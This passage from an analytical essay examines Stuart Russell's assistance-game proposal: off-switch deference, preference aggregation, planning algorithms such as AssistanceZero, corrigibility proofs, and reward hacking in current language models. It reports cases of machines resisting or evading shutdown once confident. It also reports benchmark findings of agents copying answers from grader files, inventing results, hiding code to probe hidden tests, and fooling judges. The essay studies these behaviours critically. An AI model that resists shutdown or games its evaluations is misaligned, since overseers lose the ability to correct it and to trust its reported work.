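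Carey also found that a robot can pass Milli and colleagues' test even if its code treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and it always performs the bad one. The robot predicts every order correctly during the trial period but performs the bad action forever afterwards, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

Carey proposes a separate shutdown module, small enough for engineers to verify. The machine should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its reward, prior or list of actions is wrong. He thinks such a machine is feasible but does not build one. Under bounded optimality, requiring the module restricts the programs the designer can choose from, so it can never raise the best expected score. The restriction is worthwhile because U or the probabilities may be wrong, and the definition cannot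 represent that doubt.

### Does a machine stop deferring once it has learned enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which supported Carey's work), raises a more general objection, the "problem of fully updated deference". A machine that is uncertain about people's preferences defers to them because they know something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it no longer has that reason to defer. Rob likewise gains less from asking about the hotel as he becomes more confident that Alice will approve, and he gains nothing once he is sure.

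A machine that foresees this may resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that thinks people are equally likely to want red paperclips or yellow staples. If it picks one now, it expects to achieve half of the possible value. If people would achieve 70 percent by switching it off and pursuing their own goals, shutdown is better than guessing. But the machine has a third option, which the original off-switch game excludes. It could evade shutdown, find out which goal is right, and then act. If finding out uses up 10 percent of the value, this option is worth 90 percent.

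Russell replied to Yudkowsky in the same article that continuing to observe is itself an action and may do harm, for example by blocking a railway line. He argued that if the machine is unsure whether people would allow this, the off-switch argument applies and the machine should let them decide. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it expects no further useful evidence, not when it becomes certain, and that it can foresee this point and protect itself in advance. Russell's reply works only if the machine has no easier way to find out whether its observing does harm.

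Russell also objected that the paperclip machine gives zero probability to everything people really want, so its designer has chosen a bad prior. If the prior includes the true preferences and the machine learns soundly, its final estimate will be right, and people will lose nothing when it stops deferring. Alice doesn't need Rob to wait for her approval before making a booking that he knows is worth 40 to her.

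Yudkowsky accepts this last point. He calls a machine so good that nobody would want to stop it an "aligned Sovereign". But he thinks that any learning rule people can currently state would end up far from human values, and that a machine with such a rule wouldn't let anyone repair it. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. That seems right, and it means the reply shows only that deference is unnecessary when learning succeeds. People most need a machine to defer when it has learned the wrong thing, but it won't defer if it is confident in what it has learned.

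Russell added that an estimate "0.1% different" from the truth would still give people at least 99.9 percent of the value they could have had. This is true by definition, because he measures the difference by its consequences. But Cross and colleagues showed with their railway and spike examples that an objective can match human values almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome when a machine optimizes it. A designer who knows only that the estimate agrees with people in most situations therefore can't conclude that they will get 99.9 percent of the value.

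He also compared learning preferences to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Guessing the answer is hopeless, but a person can write a procedure to calculate it and prove the procedure correct. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. The comparison is less helpful for checking the answer, because anyone can square a proposed root, while telling a machine that it has the wrong preferences only gives it more evidence to interpret by the same rule.

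People may also keep learning facts that the machine lacks, such as that the hotel has closed for repairs. As long as they do, and asking takes little effort, the machine has a reason to consult them about particular decisions. This is a weaker reason to accept permanent shutdown, since a machine that is off can't act on what people learn.

### Whose preferences count?

Most important decisions affect more than one person, and critics often ask Russell whose values he plans to put into machines. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* prints his reply, which includes a passage from *Human Compatible*. Russell denies that he wants to install a single value system. He calls "putting in values" exactly the mistake to avoid, because values are hard to get right and mistakes could be catastrophic. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, if necessary with billions of separate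 models. He is also less worried about moral dilemmas than about survival, because machines could resolve most dilemmas the wrong way without causing a catastrophe.

Modeling each person's preferences separately doesn't determine what a machine should do when those preferences conflict. Russell gives the example of a simple utilitarian machine that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities. If an action affected only people in China or only Americans, the machine's choice would reflect that group's values. If it affected both, the machine would have to make trade-offs, as the United Nations or a company would.

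The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports adding up people's utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists its conditions: the machine and every person satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, everyone has the same beliefs, and the machine prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the people's, with fixed weights. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, but Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because people choosing without knowing who they would be should give themselves an equal chance of being anyone.

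Equal weights are meaningful only if people's utilities are on a common scale. Suppose Ana values a quiet evening at 1 and music at 0, while Ben values music at 0.8 and quiet at 0. The sum is higher for quiet, 1 to 0.8. If a designer doubles all of Ben's numbers, the sum is higher for music, 1.6 to 1. Ben would make the same choices on either scale, including choices between gambles, so a machine can't learn the right scale just by watching him choose. The designer has to build some method of comparing people's utilities into U.

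Russell's view of what is acceptable goes beyond adding up utilities. He tells Gardels that if someone's religion requires killing you, your right to life wins "every time", which limits the weight that religious beliefs can have. Adding up utilities sets no such limit. If the victim would lose 1 and each believer would gain 0.001, the killing raises the total once there are more than 1,000 believers. Harsanyi's weights apply to a person's whole utility function, so they can't limit just one kind of preference. Most people's strong preferences against such killings would usually outweigh the believers' preferences, but to guarantee Russell's "every time", a designer has to exclude or restrict some preferences on moral grounds.

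Designers also choose which preferences to collect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a program that generates copyrighted stories. Counting these answers equally makes sense if the aim is immediate enjoyment. A designer who wants the program to do what people judge right overall might instead give copyright holders a veto.

### Preferences that the machine can change

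The basic assistance game assumes that θ stays constant, but people's tastes change, and a machine can influence them. Suppose a news service can score 0.6 per week by satisfying a reader's taste for demanding articles. It can instead spend one week scoring 0 while it gets the reader used to sensational stories, then score 1 per week by supplying them. Over ten weeks, the first policy scores 6 and the second scores 9, if each week is judged by the reader's taste at the time. If sensational stories score only 0.1 per week by the reader's original taste, the second policy scores 0.9 by that standard. A designer who scores each week by the current taste therefore rewards the machine for changing the reader's taste.

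Scoring by the original taste removes this incentive, but it would commit the machine to serving tastes that the reader has deliberately outgrown. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who practise an art form to learn to appreciate it. Russell's definition of preferences helps because it covers complete futures, including how a person's tastes develop. The reader may prefer a future in which they learn to enjoy opera to one in which they get hooked on scandal.

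That works until the reader changes their mind about which future is best. Serving the preferences that people would have if they were better informed accounts for changes that come from learning, but not those that come from choice, drift, or adapting to oppression or addiction. A designer could also add up a person's preferences at different ages, but would need to weight the ages, just as they would need to weight different people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say there is no obvious way to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Observing the reader won't show whether a change is legitimate, because they might reject it beforehand and be glad of it afterwards.

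### Are preferences the right standard?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for general-purpose AI. People construct their preferences from reasons and values such as honesty or health, but a preference only ranks one option above another, without including the reasons. People can use expected utility theory to work out how to get what they prefer, but not whether they should prefer it.

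They also argue that some preferences are incomplete. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equal. If the two were equal, adding a small sum of money to one would settle the choice, but often it wouldn't. The function U in the 1995 definition assigns each outcome a single number, so it can't represent such preferences.

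Their alternative is to design each AI system to meet standards for its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant, for example, would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, help with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and refuse to harm others. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another.

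Russell could accept part of this. He could allow for incomplete preferences by replacing U with a set of acceptable scores and calling a program bounded-optimal if no other program does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. Several programs would usually qualify, and the person could choose among them. He could also say that preferences over complete futures already include a person's concern for honesty or for other people. But this doesn't help when a person prefers cruelty, and the standard of a good assistant gives a clearer answer in that case. The main weakness of that standard is that somebody has to decide who negotiates it and what happens if the negotiators disagree.

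Wright and Sparks (2023) object to the definition of intelligence itself in their extended abstract, *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*. The standard model would count a machine as intelligent if it pursued pointless ends efficiently, and Russell's model would too if people wanted those ends. They argue that such a machine "isn't really an intelligent machine", because it doesn't do what there is good reason to do. They welcome Russell's move away from fixed objectives but think machines should also reason about which ends are worth pursuing. They add that uncertainty has an ad hoc role in his account, whereas a machine that responded to reasons would need to be uncertain about ends anyway.

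Russell has two good replies. First, if a machine is extremely good at achieving a pointless end, people need to know how capable it is, whatever they call it. Minsky's pi-calculating machine would be just as dangerous if the definition didn't count it as intelligent. Second, a machine that judges ends needs some standard of good reasons, which its designer or its training has to supply. If that standard is wrong, the machine may override people's wishes for bad reasons. Wright and Sparks are right that wanting something doesn't make it worthwhile, but this is a better objection to calling a machine beneficial than to calling it intelligent.

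In the student thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan objects to the link between performance and intelligence. A student who blindly follows a taught procedure may solve a mathematics problem without showing any intelligence. Russell and Subramanian's definition would count such a student's program as bounded-optimal if no other program scored higher, but this objection matters little to a designer who is concerned with what the machine does.

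### Has the dependence on the designer shrunk?

The designer now has less to get right about anything that people's behaviour can reveal. A designer who writes down 32.5 as the value of Alice's hotel can't recover from the mistake unless somebody rewrites the objective. When the prior included a 1 percent chance of −20, two objections were enough to correct the mistake. The designer no longer has to know what Alice wants, but must still allow for it in the prior and interpret her behaviour correctly. This is an improvement because allowing for many possibilities is much easier than finding the right one.

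An assistance game still depends on its designer for the choices that no behaviour can settle. The designer of a fixed objective decides how much Ben's evening counts against Ana's by writing one number for each outcome. The designer of an assistance game makes the same decision by choosing a common scale, and also decides which stage of a reader's life counts and what to do about cruel preferences. These decisions are easier to overlook because they are part of the rule for learning and combining preferences instead of the objective itself. Russell is right that he isn't putting one value system into machines, but whoever writes that rule still has to make value judgements.

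## Can a machine with limited computation carry out the new proposal?

Even if the designer of an assistance game has chosen the prior, the human model and the score well, the machine still has to work out what to do. An ideal assistant would consider every set of preferences the person might have, every response the person might give and everything that might follow, which no real machine can do outside very small problems. If the person and the machine each have three possible actions, ten steps allow 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of actions, and the machine would have to update the probability of every possible set of preferences along each one.

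### Planning for a person who is also planning

The person and the machine adapt to each other, so a planner has to find both strategies together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced this to a single-planner problem whose hidden state consists of the state of the world and θ. At each step, the planner picks an action for the machine and a rule that gives the person's action for every possible θ. The planner needs the whole rule because the person's action is informative only if people with other preferences would have acted differently.

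If the person has |A_H| actions, the machine has |A_R|, and there are |Θ| possible preferences, the number of combinations at each step is

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

In 2018, Malik and colleagues avoided this explosion with a planner that works backwards from the end of the game. When it evaluates a step, it has already worked out how the machine will respond to everything the person might do next. Since the person knows θ, the planner can calculate the best action for each θ separately and ignore all other decision rules. They proved that this gives the same answer as the full search. The method also works for people who make mistakes, provided the probability of each action depends on its value to the person.

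They tested it on a cooking task in which the machine doesn't know which recipe the person wants. When there are two ingredients, each player can add either one or do nothing.

| Possible recipes | Combinations per step | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
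| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

In one solution, a person who wants soup adds tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting wastes time, but it lets the machine infer which dish to make. In simulations with three ingredients, pairs that communicated like this always made the right dish, while a machine that assumed the person was acting alone got it wrong up to half the time.

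The faster method still needs a list of possible preferences and a probability for each. This is feasible for six recipes but not for goals with many independent details.

### An assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to a problem with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Both players can move, place blocks and break them. Each correct change earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

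Laidlaw and colleagues held a model of the person fixed and trained the assistant to respond to it. This makes the person part of the environment, as in the restated 1995 definition. They first used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the resulting assistant gave no help. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards was that placing or breaking a block usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

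The best version of PPO built 7 percent of the house, but only after the researchers rewarded the assistant for its own blocks alone and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it might gain by doing the work itself and preventing the person from acting. The learning algorithm's weakness gave the designers a reason to use an internal reward that differed from the shared score.

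The AssistanceZero algorithm learns to predict the goal separately from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network takes the record of the game so far and outputs promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of the future score, and probabilities for the goal and the person's next action. A search procedure then simulates possible continuations. It picks an action for the assistant, samples the person's response from the network's predictions, and averages the reward over the possible goals. The search results become training data for the network.

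No program could store 10⁴⁰⁰ probabilities. The network instead gives the probability of each block type at each location, which takes only 11,000 numbers. These are enough to calculate an action's expected reward because the score adds up block by block. They would not be enough for a person who considered a half-wooden, half-stone house worthless, because the value of each block would then depend on the others.

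With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training. The network had already learned what the search could add, so most of the computation took place during training. This fits bounded optimality, which limits the computation available to the machine that runs the program but not to the designer who looks for it.

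### Which simulated person?

Training lasted about eight million steps, far more than any volunteer could supply, so AssistanceZero depends heavily on its human model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models using 18 recorded sessions with five people. Real people completed 42 percent of a house in five minutes. One model that learned to maximize reward, with some randomness, completed 96 percent. A model that imitated the recordings completed only 17 percent, probably because its small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with planning completed 44 percent and predicted individual actions nearly as well as pure imitation.

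Assistants trained with the two reward-maximizing models did worst when paired with the full range of simulated people. This experimental result supports the concern that a machine that overestimates people's rationality will serve them badly, although here the mistake led to poor help rather than a reversed preference.

Laidlaw and colleagues then used the combined model to compare their assistant with two others. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, like software that autocompletes code. The other started from that predictor and learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

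| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitator | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitator had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, so its poor result may be partly due to a shortage of data. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a system's outputs determine its reward. They thought people would find it too hard to rate single actions, such as a step to the left.

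Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each practised on one house and built it four more times in random order: alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of blocks participants had to place or break. They were impressed that it removed several more wrong blocks after they broke one or two.

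This shows that a program can give useful help while uncertain which of a vast number of goals a person has. It is weaker evidence about safety, because every participant had an exact plan to follow and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The game also had no off switch, and no mistake was irreversible because anyone could undo it by breaking a block.

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a language model this way. Chat messages would be the actions and a written task would be θ. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the task was complete. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions. But the judge's verdict would be the written objective, so the assistant could still gain by fooling the judge.

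### What does a nearly optimal assistant guarantee?

Some guarantees remain when a planner is only approximate. Malik and colleagues prove one for a planner that works out its plans for a sample of beliefs about the hidden state. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest reward, γ the discount factor, and d the greatest distance from any belief the machine could reach to the nearest one in the sample. The error in the planner's estimate of the achievable score is then at most

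R × d / (1 − γ)²

If R is 1, γ is 0.95 and d is 0.01, the bound is 4, while rewards between 0 and 1 could add up to at most 20. Halving d halves the bound, but the number of beliefs needed for a given d grows exponentially with the number of possible preferences.

A program can score close to the maximum and still lack the behaviour the designer cares about most. For the more confident Rob, asking Alice about the hotel was worth 40.5 and booking at once was worth 40, so a program that never asks scores within about 1 percent of the maximum. The off-switch argument applies to an approximate planner only if the planner's error is smaller than the gain from deferring.

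### Limited agents that rewrite themselves

Approximation errors can grow if a program is able to change itself. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that this ability does no harm to a perfectly rational agent that judges every change by its present goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that are only nearly optimal.

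In their model, the agent chooses both an action and its policy for the next step. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and later steps are discounted by γ, so the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). The agent starts within ε of the best expected total. After k steps, its expected loss from then on, compared with keeping its original policy, can be as large as

ε/γᵏ, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

Near-optimality at the start allows larger losses later, because a loss of δ after k steps counts as only γᵏ × δ at the start, and this discounted loss must be no more than ε. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the maximum total is 100. The possible loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500 and the full 100 after 917.

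The loss in discounted score is very small, because everything after step 917 was worth only about 0.01 at the start. This is a problem if people care about the later steps for their own sake. Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may discount the future only because planning for it takes too much computation. In that case, the discount factor is an error that designers put in the written objective because computation is limited.

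Mistakes about the objective don't grow this way. If an agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. This is the earlier 2D bound, with D equal to ε/(1 − γ). Such an agent has no reason to adopt a policy that scores worse on its own slightly mistaken utility function.

The exponential loss is a worst case, but Tětek and colleagues construct agents that come close to it. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself without limit, that its utility function is indifferent to such changes, and that nobody corrects it. The last assumption doesn't fit an assistance game, where a person can object, but objecting helps only if the modified program still responds. A program that cannot modify itself avoids the exponential growth in loss if it is within ε of the best score in every situation it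 may meet, not just at the start.

### How much communication does alignment need?

Even unlimited computation would not remove the need for people to communicate what they want. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some of them human, who must bring their estimates of M objectives to within ε of each other with high probability. The paper constructs cases that are meant to require a number of bits proportional to at least

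M × N² × log(1/ε)

Nayebi concludes that it is intractable to encode "all human values" and that people must agree on a smaller set.

The formula gives small numbers unless M or N is very large. In the proof, two agents who must agree to within 0.01 with 99 percent probability need to exchange about 5.6 bits per objective. For one person, one machine and a thousand objectives, the total is less than a kilobyte.

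The factor N² also appears to be too large. The proof adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, but one message can serve many pairs. In Nayebi's construction, each agent holds a private number and everyone must estimate the sum. They could send rounded numbers to one coordinator, who would send back the total. The number of bits would then grow only slightly faster than N. The dependence on M is sounder, but it relies on the objectives having nothing in common. People's preferences overlap, which is why AssistanceZero can infer much of a roof from a few blocks.

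A second result is that agents with limited computation that learn from samples will, in a large enough space of situations, see too few of the rare ones that cause great harm. Nayebi therefore considers some reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designer didn't intend) inevitable. For example, 100,000 random tests have about a 90 percent chance of missing a situation that occurs once in a million. Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on safety-critical situations, which is sensible if designers can tell in advance which ones those are.

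### Paying a machine to defer

Nayebi proposes one such smaller set of values in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). The machine has five separate scores: for waiting for approval, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

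In a single round of the off-switch game, the best policy under these scores always waits for approval, because the first score is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting or shutting down. Unlike the original result, this holds however often the person makes mistakes. The machine waits even when waiting is a bad idea, such as when Alice presses the off switch at random. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for control, but it departs from Russell's proposal, in which the machine defers because it is uncertain about what people want.

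Nayebi also proves that a machine can be corrigible in this sense and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit, the person must switch the machine off whenever its action is expected to be worse than stopping, which requires the person to judge actions well.

Another theorem extends the result to many rounds, to learned scores that contain errors and to machines that create other machines. Its conditions are very restrictive. Three safety margins, calculated from the weights α₁ to α₅, must each exceed

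e = 2 × B_max × γ/(1 − γ)

where B_max is the largest possible score in one round. The definitions of the margins then require α₂, α₃ and α₄ to be greater than e and α₁ to be greater than 2e, so B_max must be greater than 5e. Substituting this into the formula gives γ < 1/11. Larger weights don't help, because they raise e as well.

The theorem therefore covers only machines that discount a reward in the next round to less than an eleventh of its value now. Its bound on the probability of failure also includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. For ten rounds this factor is more than 2.5 billion, so the bound is useless unless the errors are minute. As in the self-modification result, the cause is that a late failure barely lowers a discounted score.

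In the single-round case, the probability of failure is at most proportional to the errors in the learned scores and in planning. Nayebi infers that the remaining challenge is the ordinary problem of learning accurate scores. But scores for truthfulness and irreversible effects are written objectives too, and the proofs assume that a designer has specified them correctly.

### Can anyone check the finished program?

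Somebody might also tamper with a machine after its designer has finished it. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever behave incorrigibly. Such a procedure could also determine whether any computer program eventually stops, which Alan Turing showed is impossible. The proof relies on programs with unlimited memory. The machine M in the 1995 paper has limited memory, so in a finite, deterministic environment one could in principle check it by running it until the whole system repeated an earlier state. With 8 megabytes of memory, this could take longer than the age of the universe, so the obstacle for real machines is the time needed to check them.

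Nayebi suggests checking only a limited number of steps, and claims that a fast randomized test can establish that the probability of bad behaviour in those steps is exactly zero. This is hard to accept, because an agent might misbehave only if its random inputs happen to solve a certain logical puzzle. The probability is then zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and nobody knows a fast general method for deciding that. Testing can show that bad behaviour is rare, which is useful but weaker than showing that its probability is zero.

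### A provably bounded-optimal assistant

Russell and Subramanian had a four-step method for their simpler systems: specify the environment and the objective, specify the machines, construct a program, and prove that it is optimal. The method also works for a very small assistant. The earlier example already covers the first three steps, provided the person always answers correctly within 3 seconds. Its program asks what the person wants, starts r₄ while it waits, and switches to r₃ if the answer is unfavourable.

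It remains to prove that no program can average more than this one. No program can score more than 0.9 when r₄ is good or more than 0.7 when it is bad. The two cases are equally likely, so the highest possible average is 0.8, which this program achieves.

The proof is short because the program does as well as one that knew the person's preferences from the start. If the person took 4 seconds to answer, no program could match that performance, and the proof would have to compare the alternatives.

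For the Minecraft assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues supply the first three steps. They have a collection of houses, a human model, a score, a graphics card and a trained network. They do not prove that the network is the best program the card could run, and it is hard to see how anyone could, given how many programs fit on it.

A designer could prove a weaker result by restricting the choice to a list of candidates. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate assistants with scores between 0 and 1. By a standard statistical bound, about 2,450 independent test episodes for each are enough to estimate every average score to within 0.05, with 99 percent confidence. The candidate with the highest estimate is then within 0.1 of the best on the list, by the same reasoning as the 2D bound. The designer has to know θ to score an episode, so the tests would probably use simulated people. The guarantee would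 extend to real people only if the human model and the prior were accurate.

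## Do the AI systems now being built fit this picture?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it run code, edit files or search the web, and feeding the results back as more text. They train the model in several stages, each with its own score.

### What the training scores measure

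Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, describes the first stage as imitation learning. The network reads text written by people and scores higher the more probability it gave to the word that came next. If it gives "birthday" a probability of 0.5 after "happy", and "birthday" follows, it scores ln(0.5), or about −0.69. A probability of 0.9 would have scored about −0.11. Developers then continue training on conversations in which paid workers play both the user and a helpful machine. U in the 1995 paper depends on a program's effects on the world, but here the text already exists and the network's predictions cannot change it.

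Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank possible answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. It gives each answer a number r, usually fitted so that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If r_A is 1 higher than r_B, the formula predicts that people prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The formula is the Boltzmann model again, applied to the people ranking the answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher numbers.

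Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes both RLHF and training with these automatic rewards as typical for language models that use tools.

| Stage | Performance measure | Who sets it | Is it fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Probability given to the next word | Developers choose the text, and its writers supply the words | Yes |
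| Human feedback | The reward model's number | Raters, following developers' instructions | Usually during a round of training, but developers can refit it |
| Automatic scoring | Passing a test or matching an answer | Whoever writes the tests | Until somebody rewrites them |

Developers infer the reward model from human behaviour instead of writing it down, which looks like a step towards Russell's proposal. But once they have fitted it, they train the language model to score highly on it, as if the score were the real objective. Any remaining doubt about what people prefer has no effect on the score.

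Training is also not guaranteed to find a bounded-optimal program. In an interview for the Estonian article *TI pioneer* (ERR Novaator), Russell says that companies now train circuits instead of programs. A small change usually breaks a program, so it is very hard to improve one by many small adjustments. Training therefore searches only circuits of one design, whereas the 1995 definition covers everything the machine can run. Russell also says that newer models reason before they answer because a network that has to respond at once will fail at hard questions. In 2023 he had listed the lack of such deliberation among the main weaknesses of language models.

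### High scores without the work

If reward hacking (exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task) is common in current AI models, the standard model's main problem remains. There is plenty of evidence that it is common. For example, *Progress Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, mentions many cases of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three data-analysis tasks in which cheating is optional. The agent writes a program that makes predictions, and tries to raise its score on a public test. The researchers keep a second test hidden. In one task, the value to predict for a reading from device e is

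y = (a part that depends on the measured features) + b_e + noise

where b_e is a fixed amount peculiar to that device. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can estimate b_e from a device's earlier values. The hidden test has only new devices, so this trick fails there. In another task, the training data contain near-copies of the public test cases. In the last, the labels are coin flips, and no honest program can expect to beat 50 percent.

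Seven agents each attempted 180 runs. Two language-model judges classified 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate is low partly because it often logged no experiments. In the runs where it logged some, the rate was 46.8 percent. A judge from an unrelated model family gave a similar overall figure, 59.5 percent.

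In half the runs, the agents' instructions were to get a good public score, with no mention of validity. An agent that looked up the devices was doing what the written objective rewarded, so one could blame the objective. In the other half, the instructions included a warning against such shortcuts, but the cheating rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often when warned. The agents usually noticed what they were doing. In the runs where both judges found cheating, six of the seven agents nearly always named the shortcut or questioned the method.

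Thaman found much lower rates in tasks that resemble ordinary office computing, from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one case, an agent that was supposed to search a large log for certain records instead copied the answer from a file meant for the grader. In another, the agent was supposed to train a predictive model. It detected that the checker never opened the model file, so it invented plausible results and submitted an empty model file.

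Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models that share a design and the same first stage of training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitation, cheated in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 percent. All of their later training differed, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. Removing opportunities to cheat, such as access to the grader's files, cut the overall rate by 87.7 percent without lowering task success. Designers can therefore prevent a lot of cheating if they find the loopholes first.

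*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling these rates because they depend on the task and on the software around the model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models in 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how their test's scorer worked.

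### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure how capable a model is. METR measures capability by estimating how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

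METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the result under three rules:

| Cheating runs count as | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
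|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. As The Decoder reports, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the longer estimates depend on very few tasks.

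An invented example shows how the rule can matter so much. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three, fails at three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 percent, so the length at which it succeeds half the time is shorter than the length of these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and that length is longer than theirs. If the evaluator discards the four runs with cheating, the rate is three out of six, or 50 percent, and the two lengths are equal.

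Every row of METR's table has the same program l and machine M, in the notation of the 1995 paper. Counting the cheating runs as successes instead of failures changes only the utility function U, from 0 to 1 for each of those runs, and increases METR's estimate at least 24-fold. Discarding the cheating runs also changes the task environment, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

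The right score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The first rule is correct for a company that needs working software, since a program that passes the tests by reading the answers is useless. But a run that counts as a failure under this rule doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and an evaluator worried about break-ins might treat the extraction of hidden source code as a sign of skill.

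Once the evaluator has fixed the tasks and the scoring rule, the model's expected result is a matter of fact, not taste. METR also used other evidence, including OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's text, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model could get a different result under the same scoring rule.

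### Does a trained network pursue its reward?

The evidence so far suggests that fixed scores cause the trouble Russell expects. The main objection is that a trained network's goal need not be the score used to train it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes a network during training, but that this does not mean the network will seek reward.

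The simplest kind of reinforcement learning shows why. After each action, the training algorithm changes the network's parameters w by

Δw = η × reward × ∇ log π(action)

Here π(action) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, ∇ is the direction in which changing w would raise that probability fastest, and η is a small constant. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a larger reward makes the change larger. The network doesn't need to represent the reward or even receive it as an input.

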